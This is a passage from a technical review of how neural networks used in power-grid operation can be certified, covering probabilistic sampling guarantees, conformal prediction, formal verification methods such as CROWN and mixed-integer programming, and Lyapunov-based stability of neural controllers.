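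In the example with 291 samples, Anderson and Sojoudi use the same samples to choose the form of the ellipse and then to fit it, but the theorem assumes that the form is fixed in advance. Drawing a separate batch to choose the form would fix this flaw.

### Knowing the error distribution

The method works for any error distribution, but the engineer has to draw samples from the right one, and knowing which one is right is much harder than running enough samples. In *Assessing Gaussian Assumption of PMU Measurement Error Using Field Data*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) compared pairs of phasor measurement units, fast sensors that report voltages and currents 30 times a second. The sensors in each pair measured the same quantity in the western American grid, so any difference between their readings had to come from errors. None of the nine sets of sensors had normally distributed errors.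 Large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts, and the pattern changed over time, so the researchers could not recommend any single distribution.

This can make a certificate wrong by a factor of thousands. Suppose a network fails whenever one reading is off by more than five standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, this happens about once in 1.7 million readings. With a Student t distribution, one of the heavier-tailed types that Wang and colleagues suggest, it could happen once in about 310 readings. (This is for three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.)

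Forecast errors have the same problem. *Grid-scale Fluctuations and Forecast Error in Wind Power* (2015) reports that errors in a whole grid's wind forecast have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Carmona and Yang (2022), in *Joint Stochastic Model for Electric Load, Solar and Wind Power*, simulated possible demand in one region for 11 February 2018, when actual demand was far above the forecast. Actual demand lay far outside all the simulations when the model left out heavy tails, but the simulations mostly covered it when the model included them.

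In general, if d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the assumed and true distributions give to any event, then

true failure probability ≤ ε + d.

For ε = 10⁻¹⁰, even a d of one in a million makes the certificate nearly worthless, and no operator has enough data to rule out a d that large. A sensor that reports 30 times a second would need about 100 years to produce 10¹¹ readings, and its errors would change over that time. The samples therefore have to come from a model extrapolated far beyond the records. If a sensor freezes for one hour a year and the model leaves this out, the omitted event has a probability of about 10⁻⁴, a million times ε.

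An engineer can assume less about the distribution, but must then allow for larger errors. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) assumes only that the average errors, their spread and their correlations are known. For a single input with a known average and standard deviation, limiting the chance of failure to one in 1,000 then requires allowing for errors of about 32 standard deviations in one direction, which few networks could tolerate. For a normal distribution, the figure is 3.1.

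### Errors with a common cause

Sampling each input's error independently can badly underestimate the chance of several large errors at once. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the United States. Most affected grid operators underestimated demand, one by 11.6% a day ahead, according to Power Magazine. PJM forecast about 127,000 megawatts for 23 December and needed about 136,000, according to the American Public Power Association. The cold also disabled power stations. *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), from the federal energy regulator FERC, counts 90,500 megawatts of simultaneous unplanned outages. Operators in the south-east had to cut off more than 5,000 megawatts of demand.

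Suppose the demand forecast is far too low on one day in 100, and a very large loss of generation also occurs on one day in 100. The two would coincide on one day in 10,000 if they were independent, but could coincide on nearly one day in 100 if the same cold weather causes both.

Anderson and Sojoudi's method can handle errors with common causes if each sample is a complete set of errors from one joint distribution. The simplest way to get such a set is to take all the errors from the same past day. However, ten years of records contain only about 3,650 days, and drawing from them 25,026 times doesn't add information. Even if the days were independent and the network passed on all of them, this would only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about one in 1,200. Statistical models can fill the gaps, but they often represent the individual errors better than their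 common causes. For example, *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021) models extreme errors in 14 British regions but leaves the dependence between regions to future work.

### Conformal prediction for grid forecasts

Conformal prediction uses real past errors, so it does not require knowing the distribution. Suppose an operator has 99 past forecasts that the forecaster did not train on, and sorts their errors by size. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, there is a 90% chance that it will be no larger than the 90th smallest past error. A range extending that far above and below the next forecast therefore has 90% coverage, meaning that it contains the actual value 90% of the time.

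The calculation requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. Weather, seasons and a changing grid violate this to some degree, but coverage can still be close to the target on average. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites work by Kath and Ziel in which predicted ranges with a 90% target contained the actual electricity price 89.5% to 90.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for a conventional method.

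Average coverage can hide poor coverage in the hours that matter most. *The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026) applied conformal prediction to six forecasting methods at two British wind farms. Day-ahead coverage was close to 90% overall. But in 16% of the periods with high wind, the weather forecast had predicted only average wind, and coverage in those periods fell to about 55%. Setting separate ranges for low, medium and high forecast wind restored coverage to 87–92% when the forecast was for high wind, but could not help when the forecast was wrong. In most of the high-wind errors, the farms produced more power than predicted, which is usually easier for an operator to handle than a shortage. Missing a sudden calm in the same way, however, could use up the reserve.

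In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) check the operator's decision instead of the forecast. They schedule generation and reserves 15 minutes ahead, then count how often the actual wind and solar output would break a reserve or line limit. This is closer to what an operator cares about, because output can fall outside the forecast range without causing harm. In simulations, it also cost less than making the forecast range contain the actual output at the target rate. The targets were modest, between 70% and 95% of periods without a violation.

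Stricter targets need more data, because with n past cases conformal prediction cannot guarantee a failure probability below 1/(n + 1). *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (2026) uses this method to check whether a shortened list of grid limits is enough for scheduling. On a 2,000-bus test grid, the list never missed a limit that mattered, but about 40 cases were too few to certify a failure rate of 1%. On a 118-bus grid, a list of every limit that had mattered in past cases still missed a limit that mattered in 16.9% of new cases.

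The conformal guarantee is also weaker than a sampling certificate with the same ε. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the two methods share the same mathematics but give different guarantees. A conformal range that covers all of 999 past cases has a failure probability of one in 1,000, averaged over all the sets of 999 cases that the operator might have collected. For the set the operator actually has, the chance that the true failure probability exceeds one in 1,000 is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. Reducing this chance to 0.00001 takes 11,508 cases, the same number as in the sampling test.

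### Random errors and deliberate ones

None of these guarantees covers deliberate attacks. The voltage stability classifier of Song and colleagues, for example, withstood random changes to its inputs but not changes calculated to mislead it. In principle, an engineer could sample from the errors an attacker would choose, but the attacker can change strategy after seeing the test.

More random samples would not solve this. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many random simulations it takes to find every region a system can reach, including those it reaches very rarely. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. For 20 quantities, an accuracy of one-tenth of the starting region's radius and δ = 0.00001, the paper's formula gives at least 5 × 10¹⁴ samples, even before accounting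 for how the system's own motion spreads the possibilities further. Bounding the probability of failure takes far fewer samples because the test is allowed to miss rare regions, but those are the regions an attacker looks for. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) therefore uses mathematical proof over the whole range of inputs to cover cases that sampling would probably miss.

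## Proving safe behaviour for every input in a range

Random samples can miss a small region of bad inputs, however many an engineer draws. Verification closes this gap by calculating how bad the output could get anywhere in the range. If g(x) is again the classifier's margin, the task is to find

g* = min g(x), over every input x in the range.

If g* is zero or more, no input in the range gives the wrong label. For a network that calculates generator set points, g(x) can be the room left below a limit, such as a generator's maximum output minus its set point. A negative value means the limit is violated.

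An attack searches for an input with a low margin, which gives an upper bound on g*, the smallest margin in the range. Projected gradient descent starts at some input, repeatedly moves each value a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, and resets any value that leaves the range to the nearest limit. If the margin falls below zero, the attack has found a counterexample, a specific input that breaks the property. If the margin stays positive, a worse input may still exist elsewhere in the range.

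A proof needs a lower bound on g*, a number that the margin cannot fall below. The true minimum lies between this bound and the lowest margin found so far. *E-Globe* (2026), which names power grids as a field that has been slow to adopt neural networks, describes verification as narrowing the gap between these two bounds until the answer is clear. For networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z), this problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the number of units.

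### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a security classifier receives the loading of two lines, each as a share of the line's rating. Both readings are 0.6, and each could be wrong by 0.1. The network has two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

margin = 0.45 − h₁ − 0.5 × h₂

At the measured values the margin is 0.25, so the label is "secure". Verification must determine whether the margin could fall below zero while both inputs stay between 0.5 and 0.7.

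Interval arithmetic, the quickest method, follows the range of each number through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0 and 0.4, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest margin then appears to be

0.45 − 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05,

and the engineer cannot certify the network. But this combination can't occur. For h₁ to reach 0.4, both inputs have to be 0.7, while for h₂ to reach 0.2, x₂ has to be 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units depend on the same inputs, and in a deep network the resulting error usually grows from layer to layer.

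An exact method keeps track of this dependence by turning the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities and a variable b, which is either 0 or 1, describe h = max(0, z) exactly:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u × b

h ≤ z − l × (1 − b)

If b = 0, h must equal 0, so the unit is off. If b = 1, h must equal z, so the unit is on.

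In the example, h₁ needs no such variable because its input is never negative. The input to h₂ can be negative or positive (l = −0.2, u = 0.2), so two cases remain.

| Case | Margin | Lowest value (at x₁ = x₂ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0, so x₁ ≤ x₂ | 1.45 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.05 |
| b = 1, so x₁ ≥ x₂ | 1.45 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 0.05 |

The exact minimum is 0.05, and the network is safe over the whole range. With 150 uncertain units instead of one, there would be 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁴⁵. Solvers avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound. They fix some of the variables, calculate a bound for all the combinations that remain, and drop those combinations if the bound is good enough.

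CROWN, a method from machine-learning research, gives better bounds than intervals at much less cost than an exact solution. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines,

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1,

and substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the inputs, so that terms from different units can partly cancel. For h₂ the upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, and therefore

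margin ≥ 1.40 − 1.25x₁ − 0.75x₂.

The lowest value of this expression is exactly 0, again at x₁ = x₂ = 0.7. This is just enough to certify the network, but it is still 0.05 below the true minimum. Splitting h₂ into its "on" and "off" cases removes this error, because a ReLU is a straight line in each case.

The methods differ more clearly in the largest input error r that they can certify.

| Method | Lowest margin for error r | Largest certified r |
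|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.25 − 3r | 0.083 |
| CROWN without splitting | 0.25 − 2.5r | 0.100 |
| Exact, or CROWN with splitting | 0.25 − 2r | 0.125 |

Most of the grid results use α,β-CROWN, which combines these ideas. It adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bound, splits units where the bound is still too loose, and uses multipliers called β to account for each split. It runs on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once. If it runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

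### Proofs for security classifiers

In 2019 Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the exact method to neural networks for power systems, to their knowledge for the first time. For each state, they looked for the nearest input at which a classifier's label changes. The label provably stays the same for every input closer than that.

Such a region is useful in a control room even though the operator never knows the true state. If no reading is wrong by more than 1%, the true state lies within 1% of the measured one. If the network also gives the same label throughout that range, measurement error cannot have changed the label. The operator could repeat this check for each new set of measurements if it is fast enough.

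The solver ran much faster on networks with fewer connections. For the nine-bus grid, with three layers of 50 ReLUs, finding one region took 5.5 seconds on average. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the rest, which cut the time to 0.3 seconds and the accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. On a 162-bus grid, with four layers of 100 ReLUs, the solver had not finished on the full network after 50 minutes but took 22 seconds on the pruned one.

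They tested pruned classifiers on four increasingly realistic problems. Some use the DC approximation of power flow, which ignores losses and reactive power and assumes fixed voltages, while others use the full alternating-current (AC) equations. The last column gives the number of test cases in which an error of at most 1% of each input's range could make a correct label wrong.

| Grid and security rule | ReLUs | Accuracy | Cases that a 1% error could spoil |
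|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, N-1, DC | 150 | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| 162 buses, N-1 for 24 lines, DC | 400 | 99.4% | Under 1% |
| 14 buses, N-1 and damping of small oscillations, AC | 150 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 162 buses, N-1 for 5 lines, uncertain wind and demand, AC | 300 | 90.5% | 31.6% |

The 99.8% accuracy for the 14-bus grid is less impressive than it looks, because only 15 of the 1,500 test cases were safe. A program that labelled every case unsafe would have scored 99.0%.

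The last row is the closest to real operation and has by far the worst results. About one in six of that classifier's "safe" labels was wrong even with unaltered inputs, and an input error of just 0.1% could make it misclassify another 4.2% of the test cases. Error rates in ordinary operation would probably be lower, because many of the test cases lay close to the true boundary between secure and insecure states, where a classifier is most likely to err but an operator also needs it most.

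### A stability check on a 500-bus grid

Su and Zhao put α,β-CROWN inside the calculation that chooses generator set points. The grid has to remain stable after a severe fault, and simulating one fault takes from several seconds to tens of seconds. A neural network estimates the result in less than 0.01 seconds. Its output is a stability index,

100 × (360° − δ) / (360° + δ),

where δ is the largest angle that opens up between the rotors of any two generators. If δ reaches 120°, the index is 50. At 360°, when one generator has slipped a full turn behind another, it is zero.

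An optimiser first finds cheap set points that the network predicts will be stable for the forecast wind, sun and demand. A verifier then checks the whole range around the forecast. If it can't prove that the network's stability index stays positive throughout, the software raises the minimum index required at the forecast values and optimises again. On a 500-bus model of western South Carolina, the set points that passed involved redispatching generators and curtailing some renewable output, and they cost only slightly more than those chosen without the check.

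The proof covers only the network's estimate of the index, which may differ from the index a simulation would give. If the estimate can be 20 points too high, the verifier has to prove that it stays above 20 rather than above zero. Proving that 20 is the largest possible error is a separate and harder problem, because it involves the simulation as well as the network.

### Retraining on counterexamples

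A failed verification is more useful than a failed sampling test because the solver can keep producing counterexamples, which show where the network needs more training. On the nine-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis searched around all 8,500 training cases and found 1,152 inputs that the classifier got wrong. They used a conventional security calculation to label these inputs correctly, then added them to the training data and retrained the network.

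| Pruned nine-bus classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen cases | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Cases that a 1% error could spoil | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Cases that a 10% error could spoil | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Misclassifications fell by more than three quarters after retraining, although in other fields retraining for robustness often reduces accuracy. Part of the gain may come from the 14% increase in training data, which was concentrated near the security boundary, where the classifier was weakest. Retraining also changes the function the network computes, so the old proofs no longer apply and the engineer has to verify the network again.

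Adversarial training builds the search into every training step. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over examples of max loss( f(x + δ), y ), with δ within the range,

where y is the right answer. The maximum is too hard to calculate exactly during training, so the software uses an attack such as projected gradient descent to approximate it. A network can therefore learn to resist one kind of attack and still fail against another, as the voltage stability classifier of Song and colleagues did.

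*Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) uses random samples instead of a solver to find counterexamples. The researchers add each counterexample and some samples around it to the training data, retrain, and repeat until a validation set contains none. They then check the networks on a much larger test set. This takes far less computation than verification, but finding no counterexamples in the test set is only statistical evidence, like a probabilistic certificate.

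### Proving that set points respect the limits

A network that calculates set points must satisfy many limits at once, and the engineer also wants to know how badly it could violate them. According to *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023), earlier work calculated the worst violation with exact methods, but with the full AC equations this took up to five hours even for small grids.

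Chevalier and colleagues wanted one proof that covers all the generators. They attached extra layers to the trained network that calculate the smallest room left below any generator's limit, using the identity

min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y).

The extra layers consist of ReLUs too, so α,β-CROWN can process them like the rest of the network. The test network had 10 layers and 1,000 ReLUs and calculated set points for a 300-bus grid with the DC approximation. Each load could vary independently by up to 25% in either direction. Chevalier and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with Gurobi, a general-purpose solver, for several settings of the 68 generator limits.

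| Generator limits | Result | α,β-CROWN | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Violation found | 5.7 s | 35 s |
| Raised by 10% | Violation found | 5.6 s | 39 s |
| Raised by 20% | No violation possible | 18 s | Unfinished after 1 hour |

The speed is impressive, but for some combination of loads the network orders at least one generator to exceed its normal limit by more than 10%. The proof guarantees only that no generator is ever told to exceed its limit by more than 20%, which would still allow a set point of up to 600 megawatts for a 500-megawatt machine.

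Proving that the lines would also stay within their limits after any single outage was much harder. Chevalier and colleagues tried it only on a grid with four buses and four lines and a network with four ReLUs. Gurobi proved the network safe for all six settings of the line limits, while a relaxation without splitting did so for only two. The relaxation included the power balance at each bus, which α,β-CROWN could not handle. Chevalier and colleagues left adding this to the tool for future work.

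### Training against the worst case

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* adds the worst case to the training objective. CROWN calculates an upper bound on each violation over the whole range of demand, and the training software adds the average of these bounds to the ordinary prediction error as a penalty. Because the bounds come from straight lines, the software can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust it accordingly.

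The study tests this on grids of 57 to 793 buses, with demand at each load between 60% and 100% of normal. It compares two neural network designs. A power network outputs the generators' set points and leaves the remaining voltages and flows to a conventional solver. A voltage network outputs the voltage at every bus, from which simple formulas give all the flows. The voltage design is faster and easier to check, because a verifier can handle formulas but not a solver's iterations.

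The table shows the largest violations for voltage networks on the 793-bus grid. Voltage is in multiples of the nominal voltage, and generator power is usually in multiples of 100 megawatts.

| Quantity | Largest violation in 5,000 tests, worst-case training | Proven upper bound, ordinary training | Proven upper bound, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator power | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
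| Voltage | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Line flow | 0.08 | 38.3 | 2.12 |

The violation of 53 times the nominal voltage is an upper bound that the verifier could not tighten within its time limit of 300 seconds. There is no reason to think that the ordinary network would produce a violation that large. The true worst case lies between the largest violation found in testing and the proven bound. Worst-case training therefore helps partly by making the network safer and partly by making it easier to analyse, and the table does not show how much each effect contributes.

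Even the improved bounds are too weak for unsupervised use. A voltage 35% outside its limits would disconnect generators across the region, and 4.66 units of power is about 466 megawatts. The study is presented as the first to verify all the operational constraints of such networks, in the sense that it calculated a bound for every kind of violation. It proved that a limit always holds in only two cases: the line flows of the voltage network on the 57-bus grid and the generator voltages of the power network on the 118-bus grid.

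According to the study, software can cut excessive generator set points back to the limit. This works for a single generator, but others then have to cover the shortfall, which changes line flows. Line flows and most voltages can't be corrected this way because operators influence them only indirectly.

Averaging the penalties can also mask one large violation among many small ones. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator constraints had worst-case violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator had a violation of 10.8%. Penalising the largest bound instead of the average would target such outliers.

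Training the 793-bus voltage network took 28 hours instead of 20, and the network's voltages matched the requested demand less closely. At individual loads, the match fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for real power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The system-wide figures stay near 98% because the mismatches largely cancel across the grid, but a line that feeds one town carries that town's actual demand, so mismatches elsewhere don't correct the error in its predicted flow.

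### Grid networks in the verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools, includes a power grid benchmark called ml4acopf. Teams at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory built it from neural networks that predict solutions to AC optimal power flow. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that these networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs.

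The tools have to prove, to within a stated tolerance, that power balances at every bus and that line flows, generator outputs and voltages stay within their limits. Extra layers calculate the violations using squares, sines and cosines. Tools designed only for ReLUs can't handle these functions, but α,β-CROWN has an extension that splits their curves into pieces and encloses each piece between straight lines.

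*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists many proofs for this benchmark, often completed in four to ten seconds, as well as a real violation and some cases that no tool decided. These results overstate how well such networks would do in practice, because the benchmark's designers chose input ranges and tolerances for which a simple attack finds no violation. The designers also acknowledge that their changes to the loads don't exactly follow physical laws.

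The benchmark was still in use in 2026. Eleven teams submitted tools to the competition that year (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A version of α,β-CROWN won again.

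Outside the competition, in *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) verified graph neural networks, which take the map of buses and lines as part of their input. They checked whether predicted voltages on a 24-bus grid stay within limits when the power at each bus is slightly wrong, using ten cases for each of three designs. They present this as a demonstration that the method works, not a test of how large a grid it can handle.

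### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof can fail to show that the grid is safe if the engineer chose the wrong property to prove. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis studied a nine-bus grid that is secure when every generator, wind farm and variable load is at its minimum. They proved that the pruned classifier keeps the label "safe" as long as no input rises above 32.7% of its range. But extensive sampling of the grid model put the true limit at 31.7%. The classifier therefore labels some insecure states "safe", and the proof shows only that the label stays the same up to 32.7%.

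The missing step is a proof that the grid itself is secure in every state in a region, which is the claim an operator most needs to rely on. The conventional optimisation that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used could prove that a region contains no secure state, but it could not prove that every state is secure, so they had to fall back on sampling for the 31.7%.

A proof that a set-point network respects every limit does not show that its output matches the real demand. A network that predicts voltages could keep all the predicted voltages and flows within limits while fitting a different pattern of demand. The engineer therefore also has to prove that the mismatch at each bus stays within a set bound.

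**The power-flow model** may be too simple. The DC approximation makes proofs much easier, but it assumes fixed voltages, so a proof based on it would miss a runaway rise in voltage like the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025. The AC equations include voltage but still describe a grid in a steady state. Proofs are harder still with detailed models of how equipment behaves in the seconds after a fault. *Closing the Loop* (2022) uses such a model to study a planned wind-power hub in the North Sea, and concludes that the relation between the hub's settings and its worst-case damping is too intractable for a guarantee over all inputs. Even the best model relies on estimated line properties and assumptions about loads. If the model's flows can be wrong by 3%, the engineer should prove that predicted flows stay at least 3% below the limits.

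A proof for one grid layout does not cover another, so each change of topology needs its own proof. If each proof takes 18 seconds, as it did for the 300-bus network, covering every single-line outage on a grid with 500 lines would take 2.5 hours on one machine, and covering every pair would take 26 days. More machines would shorten this, and operators could check only outages that are planned or likely. Graph neural networks can accept a new layout without retraining, but the method of Tumlin and colleagues still analyses one layout at a time.

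Size remains a serious obstacle. The largest grid in these studies has 793 buses, whereas models of real transmission systems often have many thousands. The difficulty of a proof depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many could be either on or off within the input range, and narrowing the range reduces that number. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, the proven violations of the power networks nearly vanished as the range of demand shrank, but those of the voltage networks often stayed large.

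An engineer can prove safe behaviour over a wide range of inputs by cutting the range into pieces and proving each one separately, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 pieces, and doing the same for 100 inputs gives about 10³⁰. Proving safety only for inputs near the grid's current state avoids this problem, but the verifier then has to finish before the operator needs the answer.

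Training a network to be easy to verify reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained for this purpose, yet the verifier α,β-CROWN still failed to decide 5% of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. Making the networks robust also reduced their accuracy. One classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, but only 66.0% were provably classified correctly under tiny changes to the pixels. When a proof cannot be obtained, a probabilistic certificate may be the best available evidence, except against an attacker.

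The verifier itself can be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards only 10 for a correct one, and two of its benchmarks contain problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. Rounding is a subtler problem because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, and different machines may round differently. Ladner and colleagues found that whether a counterexample very close to a limit is valid can depend on this rounding. An engineer can guard against these errors by requiring a margin slightly above zero and by checking the most important proofs with a second, independently written tool.

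## Networks that control equipment in a feedback loop

A controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one changes the measurements that the next one depends on, so proving that a single output is safe is not enough. An output can respect every limit and push in the right direction but overshoot, leaving the grid slightly further from its target than before. If the next outputs do the same, the voltage or frequency swings more and more widely.

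### The same controller at three gains

Suppose an inverter, the electronic device that connects a battery or solar farm to the grid, controls the voltage at the end of a long line. Let v be the voltage's deviation from its nominal value, in percentage points. At each step, the controller raises the reactive power that the inverter absorbs by u megavars, the unit of reactive power. Each extra megavar lowers the voltage by X = 0.5 points, so

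vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − X × uₜ.

*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) applies this rule to many buses at once. The simplest controller responds in proportion to the deviation v, so u = k × v, where k is the gain. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1 − Xk.

| Gain k | Multiplier | Deviation at successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
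| 3 | −0.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5, 0.25 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5, 20.25 |

The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so the gain must be between 0 and 2/X, which is 4 here. At a gain of 5, every action pushes the voltage in the right direction but overshoots so far that the deviation grows.

The limit depends on the grid as well as the controller. If a line outage weakens the grid and raises X from 0.5 to 0.8, the highest stable gain falls from 4 to 2.5. A controller with a gain of 3, which worked well before the outage, now multiplies the deviation by −1.4 at each step.

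A neural network has no single gain, because its slope varies with the input. A slope that is too steep makes a forecaster inaccurate for some inputs, but in a controller it can cause an oscillation that continues long after the disturbance has ended.

### Lyapunov functions

Nobody can simulate every sequence of events that a controller might face. A Lyapunov function makes it possible to prove stability by looking at one step at a time. It assigns a number V to every state of the system. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

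V(xₜ₊₁) < V(xₜ) whenever xₜ is not the target.

The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves much like the Lyapunov function V, falling until the pendulum hangs still. To guarantee stability from any starting point, V must also grow without limit as the distance from the target increases, as *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) specifies.

In the voltage example, V = v² works. At gains of 1 and 3, each step leaves 25% of V, while at a gain of 5 it leaves 225%. The same function works for a neural network that computes u from v, as long as

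0 < u(v)/v < 2/X

for every v other than zero, with u(0) = 0 and a continuous output. On a graph, the network's output has to stay between the horizontal axis and a straight line with a slope of 4. For one input, an engineer can check this easily. For a grid with hundreds of interacting quantities, finding a suitable V is usually the hard part.

### Controllers that are stable by design

Researchers usually train neural controllers by reinforcement learning. The network acts in a simulation, and the training software scores the results and adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. Training has to take place in simulation because trial and error on the physical grid is not possible, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) notes.

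A network can perform well in training and still make the grid unstable. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, trained networks to adjust the power of inverters on the 39-bus New England model whenever the frequency deviated. The training loss of an unrestricted network converged normally, but in later simulations the network caused large oscillations. Each training run covered only two seconds, from a limited number of starting points, so an instability that developed later or from other starting points would not have affected the loss.

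Cui and colleagues restricted the form of the network so that, at each bus, the amount by which the inverter reduces its power increases with the frequency deviation and is zero when the deviation is zero. ReLUs that switch on one after another can form any such curve, and constraints on the weights prevent the slope from becoming negative. The researchers proved that every such controller is stable, using a Lyapunov function that combines the kinetic energy of the generators with the energy associated with the angles between buses.

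The proof relies on the shape of the curve, not on the particular grid, so it still applies after a line disconnects. This is a big advantage over proofs that cover only one topology. However, the proof assumes that lines have no losses, voltages are fixed and angles between neighbouring buses differ by less than 90°. Cui and colleagues also ran simulations with a more detailed generator model and the inverters' frequency measurement. The controller performed well in these simulations, but the proof does not cover them. The controller's average loss, which combines frequency deviations and control effort, was about 11% lower than with optimised droop control, the conventional method, in which power changes in proportion to the frequency deviation.

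The proof also treats the control as continuous. A controller that acts in steps of Δt seconds has an upper limit on its slope, as in the voltage example. In the simplest model of a whole grid, with rotating energy E and normal frequency f₀, the limit is

4E / (f₀ × Δt).

For the earlier 60-hertz grid with 240 gigawatt-seconds of rotating energy, this limit is 160 gigawatts per hertz with time steps of 0.1 seconds, far more than any controller would use. With steps of four seconds, the limit is only 4 gigawatts per hertz. It also falls as wind and solar farms replace generators that have heavy rotating parts.

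The voltage controllers of Cui, Li and Zhang act in steps, so they need the upper limit on slope from the start. With many buses, an action at one bus changes the voltage at others, and X becomes a matrix. A single slope limit for all buses is safe but often too strict. In a small example with two controlled buses, the shared limit is about 2.0, while separate limits chosen to leave the most room for training are about 7.3 and 1.5.

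They tested the method on a standard 33-bus distribution feeder, a local network that connects customers to a substation. They scored each controller on voltage deviations plus a small penalty for control effort, where lower scores are better. The score averaged 0.44 for the best linear controller, 0.38 for neural networks with a shared slope limit and 0.36 for those with separate limits. As in the frequency study, an unrestricted network produced large oscillations.

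This guarantee depends more on the grid than the frequency guarantee does. It uses a linear model of voltage, applies near the target, and requires knowing X. The researchers suggest estimating X from smart-meter data, which may arrive only once a day. If the utility reconnects part of the feeder between updates, the slope limits may be wrong.

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies the rising-curve idea to controllers that also bring the frequency back to its normal value. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) requires the controllers to satisfy the condition collectively instead of one by one, so they can use measurements from other buses. The study tests this with operating data from the microgrid at the University of California,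 San Diego. (A microgrid is a small local grid that can often run on its own.)

### Staying within bounds despite constant errors

The Lyapunov condition above shows that the voltage returns to its target if nothing else disturbs it. On a real grid, measurement errors keep the voltage from settling exactly at its target. A more realistic goal is an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside, as long as the disturbances stay within stated limits.

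Suppose the voltage reading in the example can be wrong by up to 0.5 points at every step. With a gain of 3, if the true deviation is at most 1.5 points, the next one is at most

0.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5.

The range from −1.5 to 1.5 is therefore an invariant set. With a gain of 1, the range shrinks to 0.5 points either way. With a gain of 3.8, still below the stability limit of 4, it grows to 9.5 points either way, enough to disconnect generators. Ordinary testing would probably miss deviations this large, because random, evenly spread errors produce a typical deviation of only about 1.3 points at that gain. The deviation approaches 9.5 points only if the errors keep alternating in sign, in time with the oscillation.

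*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) shows how to use an ordinary neural network verifier to find a range that the equipment's measurements cannot leave. The engineer starts with a trial range, and the verifier bounds the network's outputs over it. A model of the equipment then gives the largest measurements that those outputs and the worst disturbances could produce together. If these fit inside the trial range, the measurements will stay within it. If they don't, the engineer widens the range and tries again until the check succeeds or the range exceeds safe limits.

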